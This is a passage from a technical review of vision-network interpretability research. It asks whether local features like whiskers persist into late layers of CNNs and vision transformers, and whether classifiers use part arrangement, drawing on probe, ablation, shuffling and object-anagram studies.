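Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, came closer to local features by comparing each unit's activity with the part of the image inside its receptive field. They showed 1,500 ImageNet photographs to VGG-16 and recorded 250 randomly chosen units per layer. For each unit they calculated

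I(X; Y) / H(X)

where X is a property such as contrast and Y is the unit's activity. H(X) is the uncertainty about the property, and I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing the activity reduces it. The result is 0 if the activity gives no information about the property and 1 if it determines the property completely.

Information about brightness fell from the first layer on. Information about contrast peaked in the third layer and then dropped steeply. Information about orientation, which a network can compute from contrast, peaked in the fifth layer and then dropped too. Information about contrast and orientation ended up lower than in an untrained network of the same design. Information about corners also peaked in the fifth layer but fell more gradually. Information about the object's category stayed low for about half the network and rose towards the end. One would expect this order if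 each feature fades after the network has used it to build the next.

Receptive fields grow with depth, which could make any unit less informative about simple properties. To test this, Muratore and colleagues built hybrid networks with trained weights up to some layer and random weights after it. Information about contrast kept rising through the random convolutional layers but fell in the fully trained network. The fall therefore results from training, not merely from the architecture.

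Rats show a similar decline. In earlier recordings from 771 neurons in four successive areas of the rat visual cortex, single neurons carried less and less information about brightness and contrast from one area to the next. The initial rise seen in VGG-16 is missing, but the recordings did not include the retina or the thalamus, where it might occur. Muratore and colleagues also measured how many independent ways the neurons' joint responses vary. This number rose up to the third area and fell in the fourth, much as others had found across the layers of convolutional networks. Rats don't learn to see from labelled photographs, so if the resemblance is more than superficial, training to classify can't be the only process that produces such a decline.

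### Information that no longer stands out

The main objection to this view is that a layer can contain information that nearest neighbours and single units don't reveal. Near collapse, the dark cat's nearest neighbour is a white cat, but the sign of the second entry still gives the fur colour exactly. Information can also be spread over several units. Suppose one unit's activity is 10c + f and another's is 10c − f, where c depends on the class and f on the fur. Changes in c obscure f in each unit, but half the difference between the two activities is f.

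Mohan and colleagues found that the late layers of most of their models were no longer organised by orientation. But a linear probe still accounted for over 95% of the variation in orientation in every model and layer they tested, including those of a supervised classifier. The striped test images made the probe's task easy because they contained no cats or carpets whose differences could hide a weak orientation signal. The probe also used an average over all patches, so it didn't test whether the network still represented where an edge was.

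An older experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained networks to reconstruct photographs from the layers of AlexNet. Colours and the rough positions of objects were recognisable even in reconstructions from the class probabilities, but fine detail, which would include a whisker, disappeared with depth. Some of the colour may have been guesswork, because their networks often still coloured grass and sky correctly when given descriptors computed from greyscale images.

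Probes applied to individual patches do show a loss of local information in late layers. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) used probes to judge whether an object's boundary crossed each patch in a supervised transformer that splits images into 196 patches, as in the example photograph. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gives about 0.34. The score rose from 0.456 before the first block to 0.833 after the fifth. It was still 0.803 after the eighth but fell to 0.617 after the twelfth and last, close to the 0.593 of an untrained network.

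Sanghavi attributes the fall to the final block. But the patch tokens that leave this block no longer affect the class, so boundaries may still have been easy to read when the class token last collected information from the patches. A low score from a linear probe also doesn't prove that information is gone. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) describes models that combine an image encoder with a language model. Linear probes had trouble reading objects and their typical colours from the encoder's output but could read them again in later stages.

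The most controlled evidence suggests that training weakens unneeded features without erasing them. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify them by one of the three. Linear probes on the upper layers decoded the other two less accurately than in an untrained network, but still better than chance. They then made two properties each predict the class perfectly. The networks relied more on one, and in some layers of AlexNet the other became harder to decode than before training. A classifier trained on real images might likewise represent whiskers less clearly if fur is easier to use, even though whiskers also indicate a cat.

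## The view that local features are carried through to the last layers

Residual connections let a network add a "cat face" feature to its representation of a photograph without deleting the whisker features it used to detect the face. On this view, local features remain available while later layers add more abstract ones, so the last layers contain both. A feature persists by default, and removing it requires a later block to learn to cancel it.

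### What the running sum guarantees

In a transformer with L blocks, a token that starts as z₀ ends as

z_L = z₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Here aₗ and mₗ are the vectors that attention and the MLP add in block l. The equation is exact, so whatever block 2 added in response to a whisker is still one of the terms in the sum after block 12.

However, a later block can cancel what an earlier block added. If block 2 adds 3 along some direction for a whisker and block 7 adds −3, the total along that direction is 0 and later blocks can't detect the whisker. A feature can also fade without being cancelled. If other additions lengthen the token's vector from 10 to 60, a whisker component of 3 shrinks from 30% of that length to 5%. Blocks rescale their inputs to a standard size, so later blocks receive a weaker whisker signal.

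Convolutional networks with residual connections follow the equation more loosely. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) derives the same sum for them if the skip connection passes on the block's input unchanged and nothing alters the result after the addition. The original ResNet, described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), doesn't fully meet either condition, because it applies ReLU after each addition and uses a learned linear layer instead of a copy where the vectors change size. If a channel's value is 3 and the block adds −5, ReLU turns the result from −2 into 0. A transformer would keep the −2, so a later block could restore the 3 by adding 5, but the ResNet channel no longer contains any trace of the 3.

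*Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning* (2024) argues that skip connections make deep features less abstract by carrying fine detail forward from early layers, and proposes weakening these connections with depth. If each of 12 blocks passed on 90% of its input, for example, about 28% of the original signal would remain at the end. The argument mainly concerns networks that learn without labels, for instance by reconstructing pixels, so it doesn't show how much detail persists in a classifier.

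### Simple and complex features in ResNet-50

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, investigated which features of a network's last layers were already available in earlier layers. They trained a ResNet-50 to 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet and took the vectors from the layer just before the final linear one. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to extract ten features per class, or 10,000 in total, nearly five times the number of entries in each vector.

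They then measured how well linear probes could predict each feature's value from every layer of the network. If z is the feature, n the number of layers and I(fₗ → z) the information about z that a probe recovers from layer l, the feature's complexity is

K(z) = 1 − (1/n) Σ I(fₗ → z)

For these probes, the information equals the variance of z multiplied by R², the share of that variance the probe accounts for. If z has a variance of 1, K is 1 minus the average R².

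Suppose that probes on four successive layers account for 80%, 90%, 100% and 100% of the variation in a feature for green. Its complexity is 1 − 0.925 = 0.075. An ear feature with 0%, 10%, 30% and 100% has a complexity of 0.65. A high score thus means that the feature becomes readable only late in the network. (One sentence in the paper can be read the other way, but the formula and the appendix agree.)

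Fel and colleagues grouped the features into 150 clusters and examined 30 of them. The simple clusters included sky, sea, grass, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. The complex ones included ears and curves, and the most complex were whiskers and insect legs. A feature for whiskers is evidently hard to compute, even though a whisker covers only a small region.

The whisker result only partly supports the view that local features are carried through to the last layers. The penultimate layer still has a feature for whiskers, so the network has not replaced every part of the cat with a general "cat" feature. But early layers don't contain the whisker feature in a readable form, so the network can't simply have carried it through. The feature also may not be local, because its label comes from the pictures that activate it, and receptive fields at this depth are wide enough that it could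 depend on the rest of the face.

They compared the routes that the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex features take through the network. Each ResNet block has a skip path, which passes on the input, and a main path, which applies convolutions to it. At every block, they measured how well the activity on each path matched the final feature values. They used centred kernel alignment, which is high when pairs of images with similar activity also have similar feature values.

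From about the third block on, the skip path contained nearly all the information about the simple features. The match with the complex features increased gradually on both paths. Fel and colleagues conclude that residual connections "teleport" simple features to the last layer, while both paths build complex features step by step.

The early match is partly due to how the features were selected, because the simplest features are defined as those that probes can read in early layers. The comparison also doesn't show that the network carries these features forward, because the skip path would match the final feature throughout even if block 3 computed "green" and block 9 computed it again from other features. The skip path into a late block also contains everything that earlier main paths added. Because sky and grass usually cover large areas, the result doesn't show whether the network preserves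 the location of a small coloured patch.

The study also measured how much the class scores depend on each feature. Only a linear layer follows, so a class's logit is approximately

Σ wᵢ zᵢ

where zᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ its weight for that class. A feature's importance is the average absolute value of wᵢ zᵢ. After one pass through the training images, importance showed no clear relation to complexity. After 90 passes, simpler features tended to be more important. The most important 1% also became simpler during training, which means that earlier layers came to contain them.

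This is some of the best evidence for the view because it links features available early to the final class scores. But common features such as grass score higher on average because they occur in more images. The trend may also be misleading for cats, since animal-related features were more complex than most but also among the more predictive. When Fel and colleagues progressively removed the most complex features, performance dropped noticeably, although each of these features mattered little alone.

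### Skipping, overwriting and merging in ResNet18

Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, studied what happens to individual channels when a block adds its output to its input. For each channel, he generated one picture that strongly activates it on the skip path and another that does so at the end of the main path. He then measured the channel's response to both pictures after the addition:

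M = (response to the skip path's picture) / (response to the main path's picture)

A high ratio means that the old feature skips the block, and a low ratio means that the new feature overwrites the old one. If the ratio is close to 1, the channel responds to both features.

In the blocks that change the size of the vectors, most channels overwrote the old feature. The other blocks had more varied ratios, except the last, where every channel's ratio was below 0.25. Channels that skipped a block had smaller weights on the block's main path, so the block added little to them. Longon found conflicting evidence on whether blocks erase old features by inhibiting them.

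The findings that overwriting is widespread and that simple features travel along the skip path come from different networks. Both could hold in the same network, though they seem to conflict, because Longon's ratio measures a single channel while a probe uses all channels together. If a block erases "green" from one channel and writes it into another, the ratio indicates overwriting, but a probe can still detect "green". Longon also notes that old and new features in the last block had become similar, so overwriting there may lose little information.

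A ratio near 1 allows for a third outcome, in which an early feature merges with a later one. The scale-invariant channels described earlier are an example. These invented numbers show how such a channel could respond to a spotted texture:

| | Skip path | Main path | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with small spots | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Photograph with large spots | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 |

The early feature for small spots still contributes to the sum, but later layers can't distinguish small spots from large ones using this channel alone. The same method could let a channel respond to a cat's stripes whether the cat is near or far away.

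In his 2025 study, Longon counted a channel as scale-invariant if its summed responses to the two pictures were within a factor of 1.5 of each other and doubling the size of the skip path's picture increased the main path's response. He found 6 such channels in block 1.1, 2 in block 2.0, 23 in block 2.1 and 46 in block 3.1, but none in the last two blocks. Receptive fields there are nearly as large as the image, which leaves little room for a larger version of the same pattern. He applied the criteria only to generated pictures, so the channels may respond differently to natural photographs.

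In his ablation experiment, he controlled for how useful the channels were in general. In block 2.1, he compared them with random channels whose removal did more damage on photographs of normal size. The additional loss on enlarged photographs is therefore probably not just because the channels he removed were more useful overall. However, he replaced the whole sum, so the experiment shows that classification uses the merged feature but not whether it needs the part from the skip path.

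### Tests in transformers

Gandelsman and colleagues identified texture and colour heads in CLIP's last four blocks, which gives the view some indirect support. A head can read only what the tokens contain when they reach it, so information about texture and colour must be present that late. But middle blocks could have recomputed this information, so it may not be the same information that the first blocks computed.

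Sanghavi tested this possibility for depth, the distance from the camera to the surface shown in a patch. A linear probe for depth defines a direction in the patch tokens. For 20 pairs of images with very different depths, Sanghavi replaced the first image's component along this direction with the second image's, then measured how far the predictions of probes at later layers shifted towards those for the second image. If the network only carried depth forward, the shift should stay close to 100%.

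| Component replaced after | Shift one block later | Shift after the last block |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 12% | 0.6% |
| Block 5 | 54% | 6% |
| Block 8 | 76% | 18% |

Sanghavi concludes that each layer partly computes depth again. The figures don't prove that the network erased the earlier signal, because each layer's probe uses its own direction. If the directions of two successive probes are 60 degrees apart, the second probe will detect only about half of the replaced component, even if that component stays in the token unchanged. Either way, the depth that probes measure in the last layer depends little on the depth signal from the first block. But depth depends on cues from the whole scene, so the signal for an edge or a patch of fur might persist through more layers.

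Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tried to measure how much earlier layers contribute to later ones in CLIP. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP using features from that layer's input. A cross-layer transcoder also uses features from all earlier layers:

output of MLP j ≈ c₁ + c₂ + … + cⱼ

Each term cᵢ is the contribution of layer i. They measured each layer's share by how far its contribution points in the direction of the total.

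For patch tokens, most of the output came from features of the same layer, but the first layer contributed a noticeable share at every depth. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest this may mean that edges and textures persist. For the class token, many layers contributed. In the final MLP of a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, removing the layer with the largest share lowered accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 80.54% to 74.94%, while keeping only the four layers with the largest shares gave 80.56%.

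The first layer's share is weak evidence that edges survive. The real MLP receives only the current token, but the transcoder can use early features directly, even if the token no longer contains them. The sum also has no constant term, so first-layer features that are active in every image could supply the average output. The transcoders imitated the MLPs less accurately for patch tokens. Accuracy was 80.42% with the original MLPs, 80.86% when transcoders replaced every MLP for the class token only, and 68.90% when they replaced every MLP for all tokens.

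In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the class token at each block of a small transformer, at many stages of its training, and matched features that activated similarly across images. When features moved between layers during training, they mostly moved to earlier ones, by up to about 2.5 layers on average. This resembles the finding in ResNet-50 that important features became available earlier during training.

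As training continued, features from the first layer also spread over more layers, which Järve and colleagues suggest may be an effect of residual connections. A match between two layers shows that they have similar features, not that one passed the feature to the other. Because the class token belongs to no patch, the results don't show whether the patch containing the whiskers still represents them.

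### Three senses of survival

These studies use different tests of whether a local feature survives: whether a probe can still detect it, whether it still makes the layer's representations of images or patches that share it more similar, or whether the class score still depends on it.

Suppose a late layer has two entries. The first ranges from −10 to 10 depending on the class, and the second is 0.1 if whiskers are visible and 0 if they aren't. A probe can detect whiskers perfectly from the second entry. Whiskers still hardly affect which photographs have similar activations, because the first entry dominates the distances. Visible whiskers add 2 to the cat logit if the second entry has a weight of 20 in it, and nothing if the weight is 0.

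| Study | What it measured | Sense |
|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues, complexity | Linear probes at every layer | Readable |
| Fel and colleagues, skip and main paths | Similarity between images | Organises the layer |
| Fel and colleagues, importance | Contributions to the logit | Class depends on it, in the penultimate layer |
| Longon, 2025 ablation | Accuracy without merged channels | Class depends on the merged feature |
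| Sanghavi | Probes after replacing a component | Readable |
| Chatzoudis and colleagues, ablation | Accuracy without some layers' contributions | Class depends on a layer's features as a group |
| Järve and colleagues | Matching features in the class token | Readable |
| Mahaut and Baroni | Nearest neighbours | Organises the layer |

Longon's 2024 ratio measures what activates a channel, so it doesn't fit any of the three senses. Mahaut and Baroni found that supervised classifiers lose low-level organisation, but local features could still survive in the other two senses.

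Whether a probe can read a feature also depends on where in a block it is applied. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran nearly 90,000 tests with linear probes on 15 vision transformers and 18 image datasets. Probes worked best inside an MLP, just after its non-linear step, for 64.8% of the combinations of model and dataset, and on the residual stream at the end of a block for only 5.9%. The vectors inside the MLP usually have more dimensions, which gives a probe more inputs to use. These probes predicted image labels from averaged patch tokens, but a probe for whiskers could also fail at the end of a block and succeed within it.

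A feature that a probe can read may have no effect on the model's answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a transformer to count black shapes aligned with its patches. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from a shape's token with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that token with one from an image with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement did change the answer, although probes could read the count only poorly.

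Another experiment by Huang and Chang comes closer to testing a local feature. They copied the token of a second shape into an image where that patch was empty. The network's count changed from 1 to 2 only when they did this in the early layers. In later layers, the network no longer seemed to rely on that patch alone to determine whether it contained a shape. However, counting simple shapes is very different from recognising a cat, and other tokens may already have contained the information that there was only one shape.

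In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) also distinguished whether a feature is present from whether the network uses it. They estimated how much each channel of a ResNet-50 contributed to the highest logit. At every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activity was. Removing 2% of a layer's channels, chosen by their contributions, greatly reduced accuracy on the black widow spider class and left other classes largely unaffected. But an early channel can contribute a lot only because later features depend on it, so this method doesn't show whether the early feature itself is carried through to the last layers.

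### An ablation that would test dependence

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a vector's direct effect on the output from its indirect effects through later layers. Removing a whisker feature early in the network also changes every later feature that depends on it. A drop in the cat logit would therefore show that the whisker feature matters to the classification, but not that it is carried through to the last layers. To test that, researchers have to remove the feature late in the network, after the middle blocks have used it.

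In a transformer with 12 blocks, researchers could find a direction for whiskers in the patch tokens after block 4, run the network normally through block 9, and then set the component along that direction to its average over many photographs. This would leave in place any "cat face" feature that blocks 5 to 9 had computed from the whiskers and stored in other directions. Suppose the cat logit is normally 10, and falls to 6 if they remove the whisker component this way after block 4, but only to 9 if they remove it just before block 10. The last blocks then still use the whisker component, though most of its effect comes through features computed in between. If the logit stays at 10 after the late removal, it doesn't depend on the last blocks having that component.

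The network may also have moved the whisker information to another direction by block 10, in which case this test would miss it. Removing everything from which a probe can read whiskers would remove too much, because a "cat face" feature also predicts whiskers and would disappear with them. Photographs of cats with and without visible whiskers would help separate whiskers from the cat face feature. Researchers should also make equally large changes in other directions to check that the effect is specific to whiskers. Removing a few neurons may not be enough to remove simpler features such as colour, which Fel and colleagues found to be represented more redundantly across neurons than complex ones.

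Gandelsman and colleagues ran a similar test on CLIP. They replaced the early attention layers' direct contributions to the class token with their averages across images, but left the patch tokens unchanged, so the late attention heads could still collect local features from them.

In a ResNet, researchers could change the input on a block's skip path without changing the input to its main path. For Longon's scale-invariant channels, this would remove the small-scale feature and keep the large-scale one. If accuracy then fell mainly on photographs of small objects, the class would depend on a feature the block received from earlier layers.

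## Does the arrangement of parts affect the decision?

If an image classifier takes the arrangement of parts into account, moving a cat's ears below its eyes should lower the "cat" logit, even though the ears and eyes are all still visible. The logit should hardly change if the classifier only adds up local evidence. Researchers first tested this by shuffling pieces of photographs and flipping half of an animal's silhouette. More recently, they have generated sets of pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another.

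### Shuffled photographs

Burgert and colleagues also ran the shuffling experiment on networks other than the ResNet-50s and CLIP. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained for six others.

| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 (convolutional) | 79.5% | 21.7% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0% | 24.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9% | 64.7% |
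| ViT (transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| Swin (transformer) | 92.4% | 71.3% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 93.8% | 73.0% |

Shuffling an image's squares damages local features as well as their arrangement, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a network needed the arrangement. Burgert and colleagues also tried rotating each square in place, which breaks contours but leaves the squares where they were. In ResNet-50s trained on photographs, medical images and aerial images, the results were broadly similar to those from shuffling, so broken contours may cause part of the drop.

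High accuracy after shuffling doesn't prove that a network ignores arrangement. People lost hardly any accuracy when pictures were cut into a 3 by 3 grid and the squares were shuffled, although anyone can see that such a picture is scrambled. A single square with a cat's face is enough to answer "cat". The test was also fairly easy, because it mostly used photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence.

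Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki (2025), in *Learning Object Focused Attention*, trained transformers with an extra penalty that pushed each patch on an object to attend to other patches of the same object. From a test that shuffled pieces of images, they concluded that ordinary transformers capture overall shape less well than those trained with the penalty. But any such test must separate the effect of moving the pieces from the effect of cutting the image up.

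### Silhouettes with one half flipped

Silhouettes remove texture and leave only an outline. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018), networks recognised some animals and objects from silhouettes, but far fewer than people did. The researchers then scrambled the parts of silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly, keeping many of the local edges. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* summarises the work as showing that the networks used local pieces of contour but seemed to have no access to the global shape.

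Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, cut animal silhouettes in two along a horizontal line, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves. A wolf altered this way has its hind legs below its head, but almost all of its outline is intact. The change made recognition harder for people but not for the networks.

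Doshi and colleagues point out that the flip doesn't change a symmetric shape. The example cat, which faces the camera, would look almost the same. They add that black-and-white silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement. The flip also keeps everything at its original height. A network could therefore be sensitive to arrangement and still not distinguish a flipped wolf from the original, if its late filters largely ignore left and right, as InceptionV1's seem to.

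Other researchers trained networks on artificial tasks that require using the arrangement of parts. Success on such a task shows that an architecture can learn to use arrangement, but not that it does so when trained on ordinary photographs. *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024) introduced an index of configural shape, a forerunner of the anagram test, and found low to modest sensitivity across 92 existing models.

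### One set of pieces, two animals

Doshi and colleagues (2025) made pairs of images, which they call object anagrams. The two images in a pair contain the same 16 square pieces in different orders. For example, the pieces show a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other.

They made the pieces with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. At every step, the model estimated the noise twice, once for the canvas as it was, with a prompt for a wolf, and once for the rearranged canvas, with a prompt for an elephant. They put the second estimate back into the original order and added the two:

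combined estimate = e(canvas, "wolf") + R⁻¹[e(R(canvas), "elephant")]

Here e is the model's estimate, R rearranges the pieces and R⁻¹ undoes the rearrangement. Each step therefore makes the image look a little more like a wolf with the pieces in one order and a little more like an elephant with them in the other. A dark curve might end up as part of a wolf's leg and part of an elephant's trunk. The finished image is 256 pixels wide, so each piece in the 4 by 4 grid is 64 pixels wide. The prompts specified a painting with a simple black paint texture on a grey background, so that texture and colour wouldn't reveal the animal.

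A network that scores each piece separately and adds up the scores gives both images in a pair the same answer, so it must get at least one wrong. For example, if the 16 pieces have a total score of 40 for "wolf" and 36 for "elephant", rearranging them changes neither total, so the network answers "wolf" both times and is wrong about the elephant.

The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a network classifies both images correctly:

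score = (number of pairs with both images right) / (number of pairs)

The test has nine categories: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. For each category, Doshi and colleagues took the highest logit among the matching ImageNet classes (five for cat). Random guessing gets both images right in 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81 of pairs (about 1.2%). The additive network in the example could score 0 even if it classified half of all the images correctly.

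### How 86 models scored

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models on 72 pairs. The last column of the table gives some of the scores as numbers of pairs.

| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 74.96% | 77.78% | 56 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 84.1% | 61.11% | 44 |
| ViT-B/16 | Images with class labels | 76.35% | 23.61% | 17 |
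| BagNet, 33-pixel windows | Images with class labels | 61.28% | 5.5% | 4 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel windows | Images with class labels | 55.08% | 1.38% | 1 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel windows | Images with class labels | 41.38% | 2.78% | 2 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 solved 12 pairs (16.67%). The two ViT-B/16 models have the same basic architecture and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs as the other. ImageNet accuracy is evidently a poor predictor of whether a network can use the arrangement of parts.

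People did the same test. They saw each image for 750 milliseconds, then visual noise for half a second, and then picked one of nine icons. The best models came close to the human score, which Doshi and colleagues show only as a line on a chart.

Networks trained on stylised images gave many more shape answers when shape and texture conflicted, but their configural shape scores hardly changed. The same was true of networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause errors. A network can give more shape answers because it has become worse at using texture, or because it relies on local pieces of outline. Across all models, the preference for shape accounted for about 41% of the variation in the configural shape score.

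Doshi and colleagues attribute high scores mainly to training objectives that link small regions to the whole. In DINOv2's training, for instance, one copy of the network receives a small crop of a photograph and must match the output of another copy that receives a larger crop. A crop showing only an ear must therefore produce much the same output as one showing the whole cat. Training on captions may have a similar effect because captions describe the whole image.

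However, their results suggest that architecture matters too. Some versions of the supervised ViT-B/16 use rotary position embeddings, which make attention depend on the offset between two patches. An offset such as "two patches below" is the kind of information needed to check that eyes are below ears. These versions scored between 48.61% and 52.77%, although they too learned from class labels. A version with another kind of relative position encoding scored 38.89%. The comparison isolates the effect of position encoding only if the versions were otherwise trained similarly.

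### Whether the seams give the answer away

Rearranging the pieces also changes which edges touch. A network might recognise the elephant from a short curve that appears only where two particular pieces meet, without using the arrangement of the rest. Doshi and colleagues call this "border hacking".

They reply that BagNets, which add up evidence from small windows, should be good at it. Many of those windows cross a seam, yet the three BagNets solved only one, two and four pairs, while random guessing would solve about one. Doshi and colleagues cropped each image to its central 224 pixels before classification, which puts the seams 48, 112 and 176 pixels from the edge. About three-quarters of all possible 33-pixel windows, the size the largest BagNet uses, therefore cross at least one seam.

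The crop is also a small flaw in the design. It removes strips from two sides of a piece in a corner but not from the same piece in the middle, so the two images of a pair don't contain exactly the same pixels. But this too is a local difference, and the BagNets did not gain much from it.

The reply works well for features up to about 33 pixels wide but less well for larger ones. An ear or a trunk that spans two neighbouring pieces could be 80 pixels wide, too large for any BagNet to detect as a whole. Another network might detect several such parts and add up the evidence from them, wherever they are. It would solve the anagram because the two images contain different parts, without checking whether the ears are above the eyes. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that the test concerns whole objects and doesn't directly examine how networks combine parts. A high score therefore rules out adding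 up evidence from the separate pieces, but not from larger parts.

### Where in the network the pieces come together

Doshi and colleagues tested where in a transformer the exchange of information between patches matters by restricting which patches could attend to each other. They used DINOv2-B/14, which divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. In one block at a time, they let each patch attend either only to patches within a limit of one or two steps, or only to patches beyond that limit. Each step goes up, down, left or right, not diagonally, so a patch restricted to those within two steps can attend to 13 patches, including itself.

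Two steps cover 28 pixels, less than half the width of a piece, so in that block a patch in the middle of a piece couldn't receive information from any other piece. The class token could still attend to every patch, so any damage had to come from what the patches contained.

When patches could attend only to their near neighbours, the class token changed substantially and the configural shape score fell, most of all in the middle blocks. Both hardly changed when patches could attend only to distant patches. Restricting attention to near neighbours had less effect on the supervised ViT-B/16, which had a low score.

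Doshi and colleagues conclude that early blocks process patches fairly locally, middle blocks reinterpret them using distant ones, and late blocks collect the results. This is good evidence that patches share information before the class token gathers it. It also makes border hacking less likely in DINOv2, because patches on either side of a seam are near neighbours and could still exchange information.

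However, keeping only the near neighbours removes at least 243 of the 256 patches from each patch's attention, while excluding the near neighbours removes at most 13. Some of the damage may come from losing most of the input, whatever its distance. A fairer comparison would keep 13 randomly chosen distant patches.

Restricting a single block may also understate its importance, because other blocks can compensate. In a second experiment, Doshi and colleagues blocked long-range attention in all blocks before or all blocks after a given one, in four sizes of DINOv2, and compared the final class token with the original. In every size, the middle blocks made the largest difference. Information could still move two patches per block, enough in principle to cross the whole width of the image over 12 blocks. The damage suggests that the trained network depends on long-range exchange and can't just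 replace it with many short steps.

Because convolutional networks have no attention to restrict, Doshi and colleagues also compared the vectors that different images produce in each layer. They used 60 pairs of each of three types:

| Pair | Pieces | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Anagram | Same | Different |
| First control | Different | Different |
| Second control | Different | Same |

EVA-CLIP G/14, a large model trained on images and captions, scored 77.78%. In its early layers, the most similar images were anagram pairs, which share the same pieces. Just past the middle of the network, images of the same animal started to become more similar to each other than images of different animals. By the last layers, sharing the same pieces no longer made two images more similar. In ResNet-50, anagram pairs remained the most similar through the last layer.

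In EVA-CLIP's late layers, the local content of the pieces no longer organises the representation, at least for these images, though a probe might still be able to read it. Across all 86 models, the configural shape score had a correlation of 0.80 with the influence of the animal on the last layer and −0.70 with the influence of the pieces. These correlations are not very surprising, because a network can hardly name both animals in a pair if its last layer represents the two images in nearly the same way.

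### Keeping track of position

To use arrangement, a network needs to know both what a patch contains and where it is. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates these two kinds of information in each patch token:

token = overall average + position component + content component

The position component is the average token at one place in the grid across many images, minus the overall average across all images and positions. The content component is what remains of a token after subtracting the overall average and the position component. The patch at the cat's ear has the same position component as the patch at that place in any other photograph, but its content component depends on the picture.

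The study applied this to 5,000 ImageNet photographs in a supervised ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2-B/14 with registers. In DINOv2, the position components kept their two-dimensional layout into the middle layers, where the content components were also taking in information from other patches. In the supervised model, the layout collapsed to nearly a line by the middle of the network. If that line ran from top to bottom, for example, later blocks would have information about whether the ears are above the eyes, but not about which side the tail is on.

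The study also split attention's similarity scores by whether each patch contributed its content or its position. Interactions between the content of two patches accounted for the largest share in both models, followed by interactions between the content of one patch and the position of another. DINOv2 had more of these content-position interactions than the other model, which could let a patch containing an ear attend to eyes in a particular region.

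Averaging the tokens at each position doesn't perfectly separate position from content. ImageNet photographs often have the object in the middle and sky near the top, so the average also includes what usually appears there. The two models also differ in both training data and objective, so the comparison can't show that keeping the layout causes a high configural shape score. The supervised transformers with rotary embeddings would be a useful test. If the explanation is right, they should keep the two-dimensional layout longer than the standard version does.

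*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a May conference presentation, combines this account with the anagram test. It reports that high-scoring models keep positions intact into deeper layers, and that the score collapses when the influence of other patches is removed in the middle blocks. Both follow-ups come from the group that devised the test, so they extend the 2025 results more than they independently confirm them.

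### Being able to use arrangement and relying on it

A low configural shape score is harder to interpret than a high one. A network that recognised each image 48.6% of the time, independently of its answer on the other image in the pair, would get both right in 23.6% of pairs, the same as the supervised ViT-B/16. The ViT's low score could therefore come from difficulty with black painted animals in general. Networks trained on ImageNet have mostly learned from photographs, while SigLIP's captioned images probably include many more paintings.

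Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring models can classify single anagram images correctly, so the painted style isn't the main problem. But a model that recognised only some of the paintings would also get some single images right. One could distinguish the two explanations by pairing each wolf with an elephant made from different pieces. A network that only has trouble recognising paintings would do as badly on these pairs as on the anagrams, while one that adds up evidence from the pieces would do better on the new pairs.

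When the test was repeated with 1,440 pairs, 20 times as many as before, the 86 models' scores had a correlation of 0.99 with their original scores, so the ranking doesn't depend on a few unusual pairs. The repeat can't show whether the result extends beyond painted animals, because it used the same kind of image.

A high score on the anagrams shows only that a network can use arrangement when nothing else distinguishes the animals. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the fur, the eyes or the shape of an ear may each be enough to identify it. The results on shuffled photographs suggest that this is often so. CLIP belongs to the family of caption-trained transformers that do well on anagrams, yet it lost much less accuracy in the 3 by 3 shuffle than the basic ResNet-50. If networks that can use arrangement also depended on it, we would expect CLIP to have lost more.

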